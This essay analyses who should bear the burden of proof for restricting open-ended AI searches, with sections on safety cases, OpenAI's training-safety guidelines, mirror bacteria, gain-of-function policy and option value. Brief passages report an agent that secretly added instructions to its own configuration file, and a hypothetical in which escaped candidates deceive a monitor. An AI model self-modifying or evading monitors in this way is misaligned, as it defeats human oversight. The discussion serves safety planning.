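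### Certifying candidates that do not exist yet

Another objection is that nobody can prove an open-ended search safe in advance, because nobody knows what it will produce. Sheth and colleagues express this formally. Let R(t, T) be the expected harm of the artifact of time T, as estimated by an observer who has seen only the artifacts up to time t. The observer accepts an artifact as safe if this estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if

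∃ t < t′ < t* : R(t, t′) ≤ ε and R(t, t*) > ε

For example, let ε be 1. In March, an observer estimates the expected harm of April's agent at 0.2 and of December's agent at 3. April's agent passes, but we learn little from that about December's agent.

The same observer makes both estimates in this formula at the same time, so the observer can already foresee the danger and could issue a certificate that expires before December. It would be worse if, in March, the observer also estimated 0.2 for December's agent and learned only in November that the right figure was 3. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident closer to this second case, in which an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later.

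The formula also describes only a possible outcome. A program that wrote ever more surprising sonnets could satisfy the definition of open-endedness without exceeding a sensible harm threshold. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel condition for alignment (how well artifacts match human values) does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

Still, advance tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment, or releasing a system in stages and correcting it along the way.

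David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned, disagrees. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote (quoted in The Standard, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. The two positions are partly compatible, because a laboratory can learn by trial and error if it first shows that no error at the current stage can do serious damage.

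Certifying every candidate also poses a practical problem. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch, a system that searches for programs, needed about one million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A reviewer who spent one minute on the output of each iteration would need about eight working years.

### Proving things about the search instead

The searcher can avoid much of this by proving things about the containment and the process. Sandboxes, monitors and stopping rules can protect outsiders from candidates that nobody has predicted. Such a proof usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise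 uses the phrase "acceptably safe", so the standard is well short of certainty. Researchers at Anthropic think a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible and aim for a checkable argument, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

A safety case for a 30-day search might claim that the chance of serious harm outside the laboratory is below 1 in 1,000. The searcher would break this claim into smaller ones. Suppose the searcher estimates from tests that there is a 1% chance that some candidate escapes the sandbox during the run, and a 5% chance that the monitoring fails to stop an escaped candidate in time. If the two failures are independent, the overall chance is 0.05%, or half the limit. But if every candidate that can escape can also deceive the monitor, the overall chance is 1%, or ten times the limit. The searcher would therefore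 need evidence about whether the safeguards fail together.

None of those claims is about a particular candidate, so they can still hold when the search produces quite novel ones. But they depend on how capable the candidates are, because a sandbox that contains today's agents may not contain next year's. A careful safety case would include a capability limit and expire when the search reached it.

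In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Like an open-ended search, such a run produces a long series of systems, each built on the last, but it isn't open-ended because its scoring rule is fixed. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

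Many of the guidelines concern the process. As The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI recommends these measures, among others:

- Review the training tasks, and penalise models that exploit flaws in them.
- Attack the sandbox repeatedly with models taken from the current run, and close any gaps.
- Store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
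- Monitor the run live, with an alert that calls a person and automatically pauses the run before harm occurs.

The operational guidelines Mowshowitz lists also include written dissents describing how the run might go wrong, the ability to return to an earlier version, and an account of the remaining risks. An open-ended search could adopt nearly all of these measures. Because they don't discard harmless candidates, as a filter can, they may restrict discovery much less, although pauses and reviews take time.

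The guidelines cover only training, so a laboratory would need a separate case for deployment. Mowshowitz doubts that the guidelines together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He would also count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

Under the guidelines, the company's own research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve a run. But a burden of proof means little unless somebody independent can reject the proof. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later went somewhat further. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set capability limit, but they leave open who would enforce this.

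They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. The company's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and misses gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would be a particularly bad guide to an open-ended search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, improved while their language model stayed the same, so the model's perplexity would not have changed.

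### The presumption in favor of freedom

On the opposite view, which starts from freedom of inquiry, researchers don't have to justify each experiment to the public, and anyone who wants to restrict one must give a reason. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), states agree to respect the freedom that scientific research requires.

The philosopher Max More extended this presumption to technology in his proactionary principle, first published in 2004. He holds that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so people who propose restrictions should bear the burden of proof. They should count the opportunities a restriction would eliminate, judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. More doesn't rule out restrictions, but he wants them to be proportionate to the likely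 harm and to have a set date for review.

This argument fits open-ended search unusually well. Such search rests on the premise that nobody can tell in advance which candidates will lead to something valuable, so a searcher asked to prove the worth of a stepping stone will nearly always fail. Victims of an accident caused by a search can complain, but the people who would have gained from a missed discovery never find out, so an official who wants to avoid blame will tend to restrict too much. Putting the burden of proof on the restricting side offsets that tendency. Restrictions may also outlive their reasons, much as Liu's Scars accumulated until someone revoked them.

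Precaution can also do harm if only some searchers accept it. OpenAI said publicly that it had paused training even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. If careful laboratories have to prove safety and careless ones do not, the careless ones may get ahead. This is a reason to want common standards, as OpenAI does, and to doubt burdens of proof that apply to one laboratory at a time.

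Freedom of inquiry protects thinking and publishing more strongly than it protects actions that affect other people. A search that stays in its sandbox is like a scientist working at a desk, but the usual limits on harming others apply to a search that sends commands to other people's computers.

More's preference for proven threats also works badly for new hazards. Every threat is hypothetical until it has happened once, so the preference gives little protection against a harm whose first occurrence would be a catastrophe. Waiting for proof is reasonable if people can recover from the first accident, and More himself would discount harms people can adapt to. But his principle gives little weight to the value of delay when a harm would spread and could not be reversed.

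The Wingspread participants and More disagree less than their reputations suggest. Both want an open process and an examination of the alternatives. They mainly differ over what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for open-ended search.

### Mirror life

Biologists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, recently put the burden of proving safety on anyone who wants to create them. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

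In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Some of the 38 scientists had worked towards mirror cells. They argued that immune systems might largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, because many defences depend on the shape of molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The bacteria could therefore spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

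The group concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. The default is therefore not to create them, and the burden of persuasion falls on anyone who wants to. The group did not think built-in biological safeguards would be enough. It also judged that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so researchers could stop before anyone had invested much in making them.

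Mirror bacteria come close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, but not making the bacteria would prevent one, provided that everyone complies. We would seem to give up little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, without a living mirror cell. Containment, the obvious alternative, could fail. Very few open-ended searches meet the conditions so well, though one that designed self-spreading organisms might.

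OpenAI has adopted a similar default for one kind of AI research. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026) quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". But this default will be harder to maintain than the one on mirror bacteria, because laboratories already run systems that partly improve themselves and have a large commercial incentive to go further.

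Scientists continued to discuss mirror life at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and that year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. There has been less agreement about earlier steps, especially building a mirror ribosome. A ribosome assembles proteins in a cell, and a mirror version could make long mirror proteins far more easily than chemists can. It would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued for allowing the molecular research to continue.

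A mirror ribosome is thus a stepping stone to both the drugs and the danger. The case for barring it is weaker than the case for barring the bacterium, because more useful work depends on the ribosome. Biologists know what the ribosome leads to, but in an open-ended search, people often don't learn that a candidate was a step towards something dangerous or valuable until its descendants have appeared.

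## Can the burden be set by weighing the costs of error?

Someone deciding whether to exclude a class of candidates from a search can mistakenly permit a harmful class, or bar a harmless one that would have led to discoveries. If they start out favoring neither precaution nor freedom of inquiry, they can estimate how likely and how bad each mistake would be, then choose the option with the smaller expected loss. This method avoids Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option, because it counts the risks of restricting a search as well as the risks of running it.

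### How the stakes set the standard of proof

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a standard of proof should depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. Civil courts ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Kaplow suspects that this 50% threshold appeals to people largely because it is an obvious place to settle. We don't choose medical treatments that way. A cheap vitamin with almost no side effects can make sense for a patient with only a small chance of benefiting, while a dangerous cancer treatment makes sense only for someone who almost certainly needs it.

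Suppose permitting a harmful class of candidates causes a net loss of 180 points, and barring a harmless one causes a net loss of 20. The two expected losses are equal when the probability of harm is 10%, since 0.1 × 180 = 0.9 × 20. A regulator should therefore bar a class that is 85% likely to be harmless, although the class would pass under a civil court's standard. High stakes alone don't lower the threshold, because it stays at 10% if both losses double.

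The decision also depends on how common harmful classes are. Suppose a test flags 90% of harmful classes and 10% of harmless ones. If one class in ten is harmful, a flagged class is 50% likely to be harmful, and the regulator should bar it. If only one in a hundred is harmful, the probability falls to about 8%, and the regulator should permit the class.

This reasoning applies to decisions about future conduct, such as drug approvals and driving licences. Kaplow treats judgments about past conduct differently, because the prospect of a penalty changes what people do beforehand. Penalties deter harmful acts, but they also discourage useful ones, because people may fear being penalised by mistake. The best standard then depends on how many harmful and useful acts the penalties would prevent, and hardly at all on whether a particular defendant is probably guilty.

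An exclusion mainly concerns future conduct, but a laboratory that expects an exclusion might never build the archive it would affect. Kaplow discusses mixed cases like this, including drug companies that decide whether to invest in research before knowing whether a regulator will approve the result.

He calls the default "immaterial" when a tribunal weighs future harms and benefits in this way. Under a demanding standard of proof, the default decides a wide range of cases, but this weighing uses only one threshold. The regulator bars the class above 10% and permits it below 10%, so the default matters only in an exact tie.

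### Can scientists leave the weighing to others?

A similar idea in the philosophy of science is inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observes that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He thinks the strength required should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

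One reply is that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to somebody else. Jeffrey (1956) defends a version of this reply in which scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Rudner answers that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that it is correct. His answer seems a little hasty, since a scientist could report a range or describe the remaining doubt.

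A better answer, from Douglas (2000) in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, is that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical looked for liver tumours in rats. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency and then for the paper industry, and the tumour counts differed each time. In the last review, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting every doubtful growth as cancer makes unnecessary regulation more likely, while counting none makes harm to the public more likely.

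People who review an AI search will also meet borderline cases. Suppose that out of 200 trial searches, 2 clearly did damage and 8 deleted files that the user may or may not have wanted. The estimated chance of harm is 1% if the reviewers ignore the doubtful cases and 5% if they count them as harmful. If the threshold for an exclusion is 3%, the reviewers in effect decide on the exclusion when they classify these cases, perhaps without knowing it. They should at least report both figures.

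### A rule for exclusions

The same weighing gives a simple rule for exclusions. It needs five quantities:

- h is the chance of serious harm if the search runs without the exclusion.
- H is the size of that harm.
- e is the share of the expected harm that the exclusion prevents.
- c is the chance that the exclusion costs the search a discovery, and D is the value of that discovery.
- K is the cost of running the exclusion, including tests and reviews.

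Strictly, that is six, because the lost discovery needs both a probability and a value. Without the exclusion, the expected loss is h·H. With it, the expected loss is (1 − e)·h·H + c·D + K. The exclusion is therefore worth having when

e·h·H > c·D + K

Kaplow's simplest model assumes that everyone obeys a prohibition and that enforcing it costs nothing. Here, e accounts for a filter that misses some cases or a search that finds the hazard again by another route, and K accounts for the cost of enforcement.

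Suppose the discovery is worth 100 points, with a 20% chance of losing it, and the exclusion uses 2 points to run and prevents 70% of the harm. The right-hand side is then 22. If the possible harm is 10,000 points, the exclusion is worthwhile when h exceeds 22/7,000, or about 0.3%. If the harm is 500 points, h has to exceed 22/350, or about 6.3%. Two people who disagree only about the size of a possible accident can therefore need evidence of very different strength.

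This compares the exclusion with having no rule at all, but another rule may achieve more with smaller losses. Suppose the exclusion bans the search from generating the candidates, and the alternative bans only their deployment. The deployment ban would prevent only 50% of the harm, but it would lose no discoveries and running it would lose 4 points. With H = 500 and h = 10.5%, the expected harm is 52.5. The generation ban prevents 36.75 of this and loses 22, for a net gain of 14.75. The deployment ban prevents 26.25 and loses 4, for a net gain of 22.25. The generation ban is better only when h exceeds 18%, so its supporters would have to show that it improves on the deployment ban as well as on having no rule.

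### What a test is worth

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Douglas points out that only a better test can reduce both. Better tests can be expensive. The usual dioxin studies put 50 rats in each dose group, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Whether a test is worth its price depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much that change would save.

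This example leaves out the bar on deployment to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose that H is 500 and that h is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The average is 10.5%, so without further evidence the ban on generation is worthwhile, with the net gain of 14.75 calculated above. A perfect test would reveal which value is right. At 20%, the ban has a net gain of 48, so the regulator would keep it. At 1%, it has a net loss of 18.5, so the regulator would drop it, for a net gain of zero. The average net gain with the test is therefore half of 48, or 24, which makes the test worth up to 24 − 14.75 = 9.25 points.

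An imperfect test is worth much less. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, a reassuring result still leaves a 20% chance that h is at the higher value. Keeping the ban would then lose 5.2 points on average, so the regulator should drop it. A reassuring result comes up half the time, so the test is worth 2.6 points. If the test is right less than about 72% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the regulator should keep the ban whatever the result.

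The other quantities are uncertain too. In each row of this table, one quantity has two equally likely values and the rest are fixed at their averages.

| Quantity in doubt | Possible values | Net gain from the ban | Most that a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, h | 1% or 20% | −18.5 or 48 | 9.25 |
| Chance of a lost discovery, c | 0% or 40% | 34.75 or −5.25 | 2.63 |
| Share of harm prevented, e | 40% or 100% | −1 or 30.5 | 0.5 |

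With these numbers, the two sides should investigate the hazard before arguing about how much the exclusion limits discovery. If h and c are both in doubt, a perfect test of the hazard is still worth 9.25, and a perfect test of lost discoveries adds less than 0.4 to that. Settling whether exclusions cripple a search may therefore hardly affect the decision. With a smaller hazard or a more valuable discovery, it could be better to investigate lost discoveries first.

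### Who should have to supply the evidence?

This changes the question from who must prove what to who can supply the most useful evidence with the fewest resources. Suppose a laboratory could run a perfect test of the hazard for 2 points because it already has the archive and the logs, while an outside group would have to spend 12 points to rebuild the search. The test is worth 9.25 points, so running it gains 7.25 points if the laboratory does it and loses 2.75 if the outside group does. If the outside group had the duty to produce the evidence, it would sensibly do nothing, and a useful test would never happen.

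The laboratory won't always be the one that can supply evidence most easily. It can measure how often its agents try to leave a sandbox, but a hospital or an electricity company knows better what would happen if an agent got into its systems. One side might therefore have to supply evidence about h and c while another supplies evidence about H.

A party that can supply evidence cheaply may still not want to. In the example, the exclusion stands until somebody produces new evidence, so the laboratory has a reason to pay for a test with an even chance of lifting it. Suppose instead that h is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The average is 5.5%, which is below the threshold of 6.3%, so the regulator permits the search. A perfect test would still be worth 6.5 points, but the laboratory can only lose by running it. The duty to produce evidence therefore matters most when the current estimate favors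 the party that holds the evidence.

### Estimating discoveries that nobody can foresee

The value of a lost discovery is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and a figure like D = 100 can look made up.

The rule doesn't require an exact figure, however. With h at 10.5% and H at 500, the exclusion is worthwhile as long as the expected loss of discovery, c·D, stays below 34.75, so two people who estimate c·D at 5 and 25 would reach the same decision.

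Estimating an average is also easier than foreseeing a particular discovery. An insurer can set a premium without knowing which house will burn down. A laboratory that has run 50 searches could check how often its best discoveries had an ancestor in the class it might now exclude. The estimate would be rough, since there might have been other routes to those discoveries, and it depends on the next search resembling the last 50. If one search in a thousand produces nearly all the value, a sample of 50 will usually not include one.

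The objection has some force, but it doesn't support going back to a simpler rule, because a regulator who leaves D out of the calculation is in effect setting it at zero. Kaplow observes that if a standard based only on probabilities is easier to apply, that is because it ignores harms and benefits.

### When a rare disaster dominates the average

H is an average over all possible accidents, and a few extreme ones can account for most of it. Suppose that 80% of accidents do 10 points of harm and that each tenfold increase in harm makes an accident five times rarer, up to a maximum of 1 million points. The average is then about 504 points, close to the 500 in the example. But just over half of it comes from the worst kind of accident, which happens about once in 3,900 accidents. Someone studying 100 past accidents would have a 97% chance of seeing none of that kind.

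Leaving out that worst kind reduces the average to 248 and raises the threshold for h from about 6.2% to 12.7%. With h at 10.5%, the decision changes from excluding to permitting. Extending the same pattern to accidents that cost 10 billion points raises the average to about 8,200 and lowers the threshold to roughly 0.4%. Past accidents can't show which version is right.

The possible harm can sometimes be limited in practice, because a search can do only as much damage as its access allows. If it runs in a sandbox with no network connection, engineers may have good reason to treat a ruined computer as the worst outcome. Where nobody can defend a limit, as with designs for organisms that spread by themselves, the weighing has no stable result, and the case for precaution is stronger. A discovery can also be extremely valuable, such as a cure for a common disease, but under Steel's consistency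 requirement the route to it must be as credible as the route to the disaster.

Rudner wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had required it to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the problem that way. Stating the required probability lets other people dispute it. Under the rule above, the choice would still be final, though waiting to learn more may also have value.

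### Whose numbers, and whose losses?

Each side is likely to exaggerate the quantity that helps its case. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of losing a discovery at 40% and the possible harm at 250 points, while a regulator puts them at 10% and 1,000. If they agree on everything else, the laboratory's threshold for h is 24% and the regulator's is 1.7%, yet both can claim to have weighed the costs carefully.

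The calculation at least shows where the two sides disagree. They could give the two disputed estimates to someone with no stake in the result, or each side could publish its estimates before seeing any test results, so that others can later check whose were closer. Neither remedy works well for harms that have never happened. An elaborate calculation can also make bias harder to find, because few people have time to check it.

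Adding up gains and losses can also hide who receives them. In the dioxin case, Douglas notes that too much regulation costs industry money, while too little harms public health. Suppose that h is 5% and H is 500. The exclusion would prevent 17.5 points of expected harm but forgo 22 points of benefit, so the rule permits the search. If the laboratory and its customers receive the 22 points and strangers bear the 17.5, the search improves the total but leaves the strangers worse off.

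The laboratory could compensate them in full and still be 4.5 points ahead. That would answer the objection if it actually paid, for example under strict liability backed by insurance. But no payment compensates somebody who has died, and a large enough accident would bankrupt the laboratory before it could pay in full.

The regulator could also give more weight to harm that falls on people who never agreed to the risk. If this harm counts double, the exclusion prevents the equivalent of 35 points, and the regulator should adopt it. The threshold for h falls from 6.3% to 3.1%. The right weight is a moral judgment, so no experiment can determine it. Future patients who would lose from a missed discovery should get the same extra weight.

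### The gain-of-function assessment

The United States tried this exercise on a large scale in biology. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus or microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, partly to understand natural outbreaks and help prepare for or prevent them. The research could produce useful knowledge, but an accident could start an epidemic.

In October 2014, the government paused federal funding for some of this work while it decided what to do, and the pause lasted until 2017. According to the minutes of a federal biosecurity board, NSABB (2016), the pause covered research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* puts the contract at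 $1.1 million.

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) summarises the eight-month study he led. The study assessed accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits separately. He calls the accident assessment quantitative and the misuse assessment only semi-quantitative. The study compared research on modified pathogens with research on natural ones to find out how much the modification changed the risk.

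NIH had also asked for an absolute measure of the risk of an accident, but the team couldn't provide one because too much data was missing, as Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*. They found only one source that had measured human error directly in biological laboratories, a study of bites among veterinary technicians. They had to take most of their error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents, or even of how many high-containment laboratories it had.

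The exclusion rule needs an absolute measure of risk, not just a relative one. Suppose the threshold is 6.3%, as in the earlier example, and a modified virus is ten times as risky to study as the natural one. If the natural virus carries a 0.1% chance of a serious accident, the modified one carries 1%, and the work should go ahead. But if the natural virus carries 1%, the modified one carries 10%, and the work should stop. Ritterson and Casagrande say that without absolute figures, participants in the debate could not settle what level of risk was acceptable to begin with.

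The assessment was more useful for deciding how to make the work safer. It identified human error as the main source of accident risk. In one set of scenarios, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. A laboratory could use that finding to improve its training and alarms whether or not the pause continued.

Ritterson and Casagrande argue that much of the missing data would have been cheap to collect. They propose spending $5 million a year, about 0.1% of one NIH institute's budget, on biosafety research and a national system for reporting accidents and near misses. NSABB recommended such a system, but the White House guidance of January 2017 didn't address it. The government seems to have undervalued testing, since it held up a whole field for lack of evidence it had never paid anyone to gather.

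Outsiders also had trouble checking the work. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complains that he had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and he covered only the chapter on accidents. The NSABB working group records that NIH also commissioned a separate ethical analysis, which suggests that nobody expected the risk-benefit study to settle the moral questions.

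### From a pause to a prohibition

Since 2025, American policy has relied more on prohibition. That year, President Trump ordered research funders to suspend or review work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which followed in July 2026, states that in some clear cases the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research under any circumstances. The government has weighed the benefits and risks once for the whole class, and a scientist can't reopen that decision by showing that one project is unusually promising.

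Other projects still get an individual assessment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that potentially dangerous work can still receive funding after a risk-benefit analysis, a plan for reducing the risk, and a review by an independent body. Researchers and their institutions must assess the risks and benefits before they apply, so the people closest to the work produce the evidence and somebody else judges it. This is close to the arrangement that follows from the value-of-a-test argument, at least where the researchers can produce the evidence more easily than anyone else.

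The policy is also much broader than the 2014 pause. It can apply to any biological agent, and institutions must screen all their life-science research for the risks it covers. Screening everything catches hazards that a list would miss, but it raises the running cost K and the chance of barring harmless work.

Scientists disagree about where the balance lies. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight of this research, says the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Other scientists complain that the policy's language about weighing risks and benefits is too broad for them to know in advance whether an experiment would break the rules. Researchers who break them can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Vague rules with heavy penalties are likely to have the chilling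 effect that Kaplow describes, because cautious researchers will also avoid experiments that the rules would have allowed.

About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which, critics point out, spreads slowly and is treatable. The new policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). But UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says that work already on hold will stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Until then, the projects remain stopped by default, without anyone having to show that any of them is dangerous.

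## Does it matter which mistake can be undone?

Comparing the expected losses from two mistakes treats the decision as final. But a regulator who bars a class of candidates today can usually allow it next year, whereas nobody can take back a dangerous design once it is public. This suggests instead placing the heavier burden of proof on whoever proposes an irreversible step. A laboratory that wants to publish an agent's code would have to make the stronger case, and so would a regulator who wants the laboratory to destroy its archive.

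### The value of keeping an option open

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about whether to develop wild land. Development is irreversible, while an owner who leaves the land wild can still develop it later. If the owner expects to learn more about the land's value, leaving it wild is worth more than today's estimates suggest. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. It applies even to an owner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

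Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a regulator has barred a class of candidates and is deciding whether to open it. The class would yield a discovery worth 60 points if the search could use it now, or 50 points a year from now. There is a 10% chance that the class is hazardous, in which case opening it also causes a permanent loss of 500 points. The regulator's options are worth the following:

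- Open the class now: 60 − 0.1 × 500 = 10.
- Wait a year, learn the truth, and open the class only if it is harmless: 0.9 × 50 = 45.
- Wait a year and learn nothing: 0, because opening the class is then worth 50 − 0.1 × 500 = 0, and so is leaving it closed.

A regulator choosing only between opening the class now and never opening it would open it, since 10 is more than 0. If the regulator can wait and learn first, waiting is better. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two measures of the gain. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who waits, here 45 − 0 = 45. The net value of waiting, a measure from investment theory, is here 45 − 10 = 35. The regulator could therefore spend up to 35 points on research into the hazard and still do at least as well as by opening the class now.

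More generally, let A be the value of the discovery now, B its value later, p the chance of a hazard and L the loss it would cause. Waiting and learning the truth is better than opening now when

p(L − B) > A − B

The left side is the expected saving from keeping a hazardous class closed (45 in the example), and the right side is the loss from delay (10). Waiting is worthwhile whenever p is above about 2.2%, whereas a regulator who could decide only once would open the class at any p below 12%.

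Waiting can be better than opening now even if the research might fail. If the research has probability s of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 45s, which is better than opening now if s is above about 22%. If the research always gives an answer, but the answer is right only with probability r, waiting is worth 90r − 45, which is better than opening now if r is above about 61%.

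Without any research, the regulator loses 10 points by waiting. In models of this kind, information often arrives by itself as time passes. That is plausible for the future popularity of a wilderness, but nobody learns whether a class of agents is hazardous just by waiting, and a ban on testing them rules out the most direct way to find out. People who defend an exclusion as a way to gain time should therefore say what research will take place during that time, who will pay for it, and what results would lead them to lift the rule.

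### When learning favours less caution

It seems natural that the more people expect to learn, the more they should favour a choice they can reverse. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves this for all-or-nothing choices. An irreversible choice has the same expected value however much information arrives later, because nobody can act on that information. Better information can raise the value of a reversible choice but cannot lower it, so if the reversible choice was better with poor information, it is still better with good information.

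The same is true of some choices about how much to do. In another of Epstein's models, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways, and paves less now if better information is coming. But in a model of saving, the prospect of better information can make people save more or less. People can't invest money they have already spent, so expecting to know more about investments seems to be a reason to save. However, better information will also make them richer later, which is a reason to spend more today. The outcome depends on their relative risk aversion, α, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. They save more if α is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

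A search could face a similar choice. Suppose a laboratory allows its agents ten days of access to live systems over two years, and each day used this year yields one discovery. Next year, only one of four classes of candidates will be productive, yielding four discoveries a day while the others yield none. If the laboratory won't know which class that is, it can divide its days evenly among all four and average one discovery a day. It should then use five days each year.

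If the laboratory expects to find out before next year begins, the days it saves will be four times as productive. With α = 1/2, it should use only two days this year. With α = 2, which describes a laboratory that badly wants to avoid a poor year, it should use about 6.7 days. In the second case, the prospect of learning would lead it to take more irreversible risk now, because it can count on good results later.

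*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* replies that the expected effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are unwilling to trade results in one period for results in another. The prospect of learning is therefore a reliable argument for waiting when the choice is only whether to open a class, but a less reliable guide to how quickly a search should expand or how much live access its agents should have.

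Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but accepts a version based on option value. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. An option may not be worth buying, however, and the one in the example wouldn't be at more than 35 points.

Sunstein also cautions against applying the idea mechanically. He points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves in one direction. A patient's death while a drug waits for approval is permanent, and so are the ten points that the regulator gives up by waiting a year. Each side therefore has to show that a mistake would have a large permanent effect, not just some permanent effect.

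### Reopening a class of candidates

An exclusion is easiest to lift if the laboratory saved the archive as it was when the rule took effect, along with the code, the random seeds and the version of the language model. The laboratory can then start a new branch from that point without the rule. If the rule took effect after 2,000 tests in a search of 10,000, the new branch needs 8,000 more tests. That would be tolerable for a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose runs took about two weeks.

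If the laboratory has only the current archive, lifting the rule may achieve little. By then the search has used thousands of tests to improve the permitted candidates, so newcomers from the reopened class will usually score worse. A search that favours high scorers will rarely choose them as parents, even if their descendants would eventually have been better. This path dependence can make a temporary exclusion permanent in effect. Even a complete copy of the archive may not be enough if the supplier has since withdrawn the language model.

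The OECD notes that policy costs can also be irreversible. Its example is a fishing fleet, an investment that is hard to convert to another use. Likewise, a laboratory that dismisses a research team or rebuilds its software around an exclusion may not be able to undo the change cheaply.

The two-period example shows how much permanence matters. With everything else unchanged, waiting and learning is better than opening now if the discovery would still be worth more than about 11 of its original 60 points. A year's delay would rarely reduce its value below that level, but the loss of an archive might.

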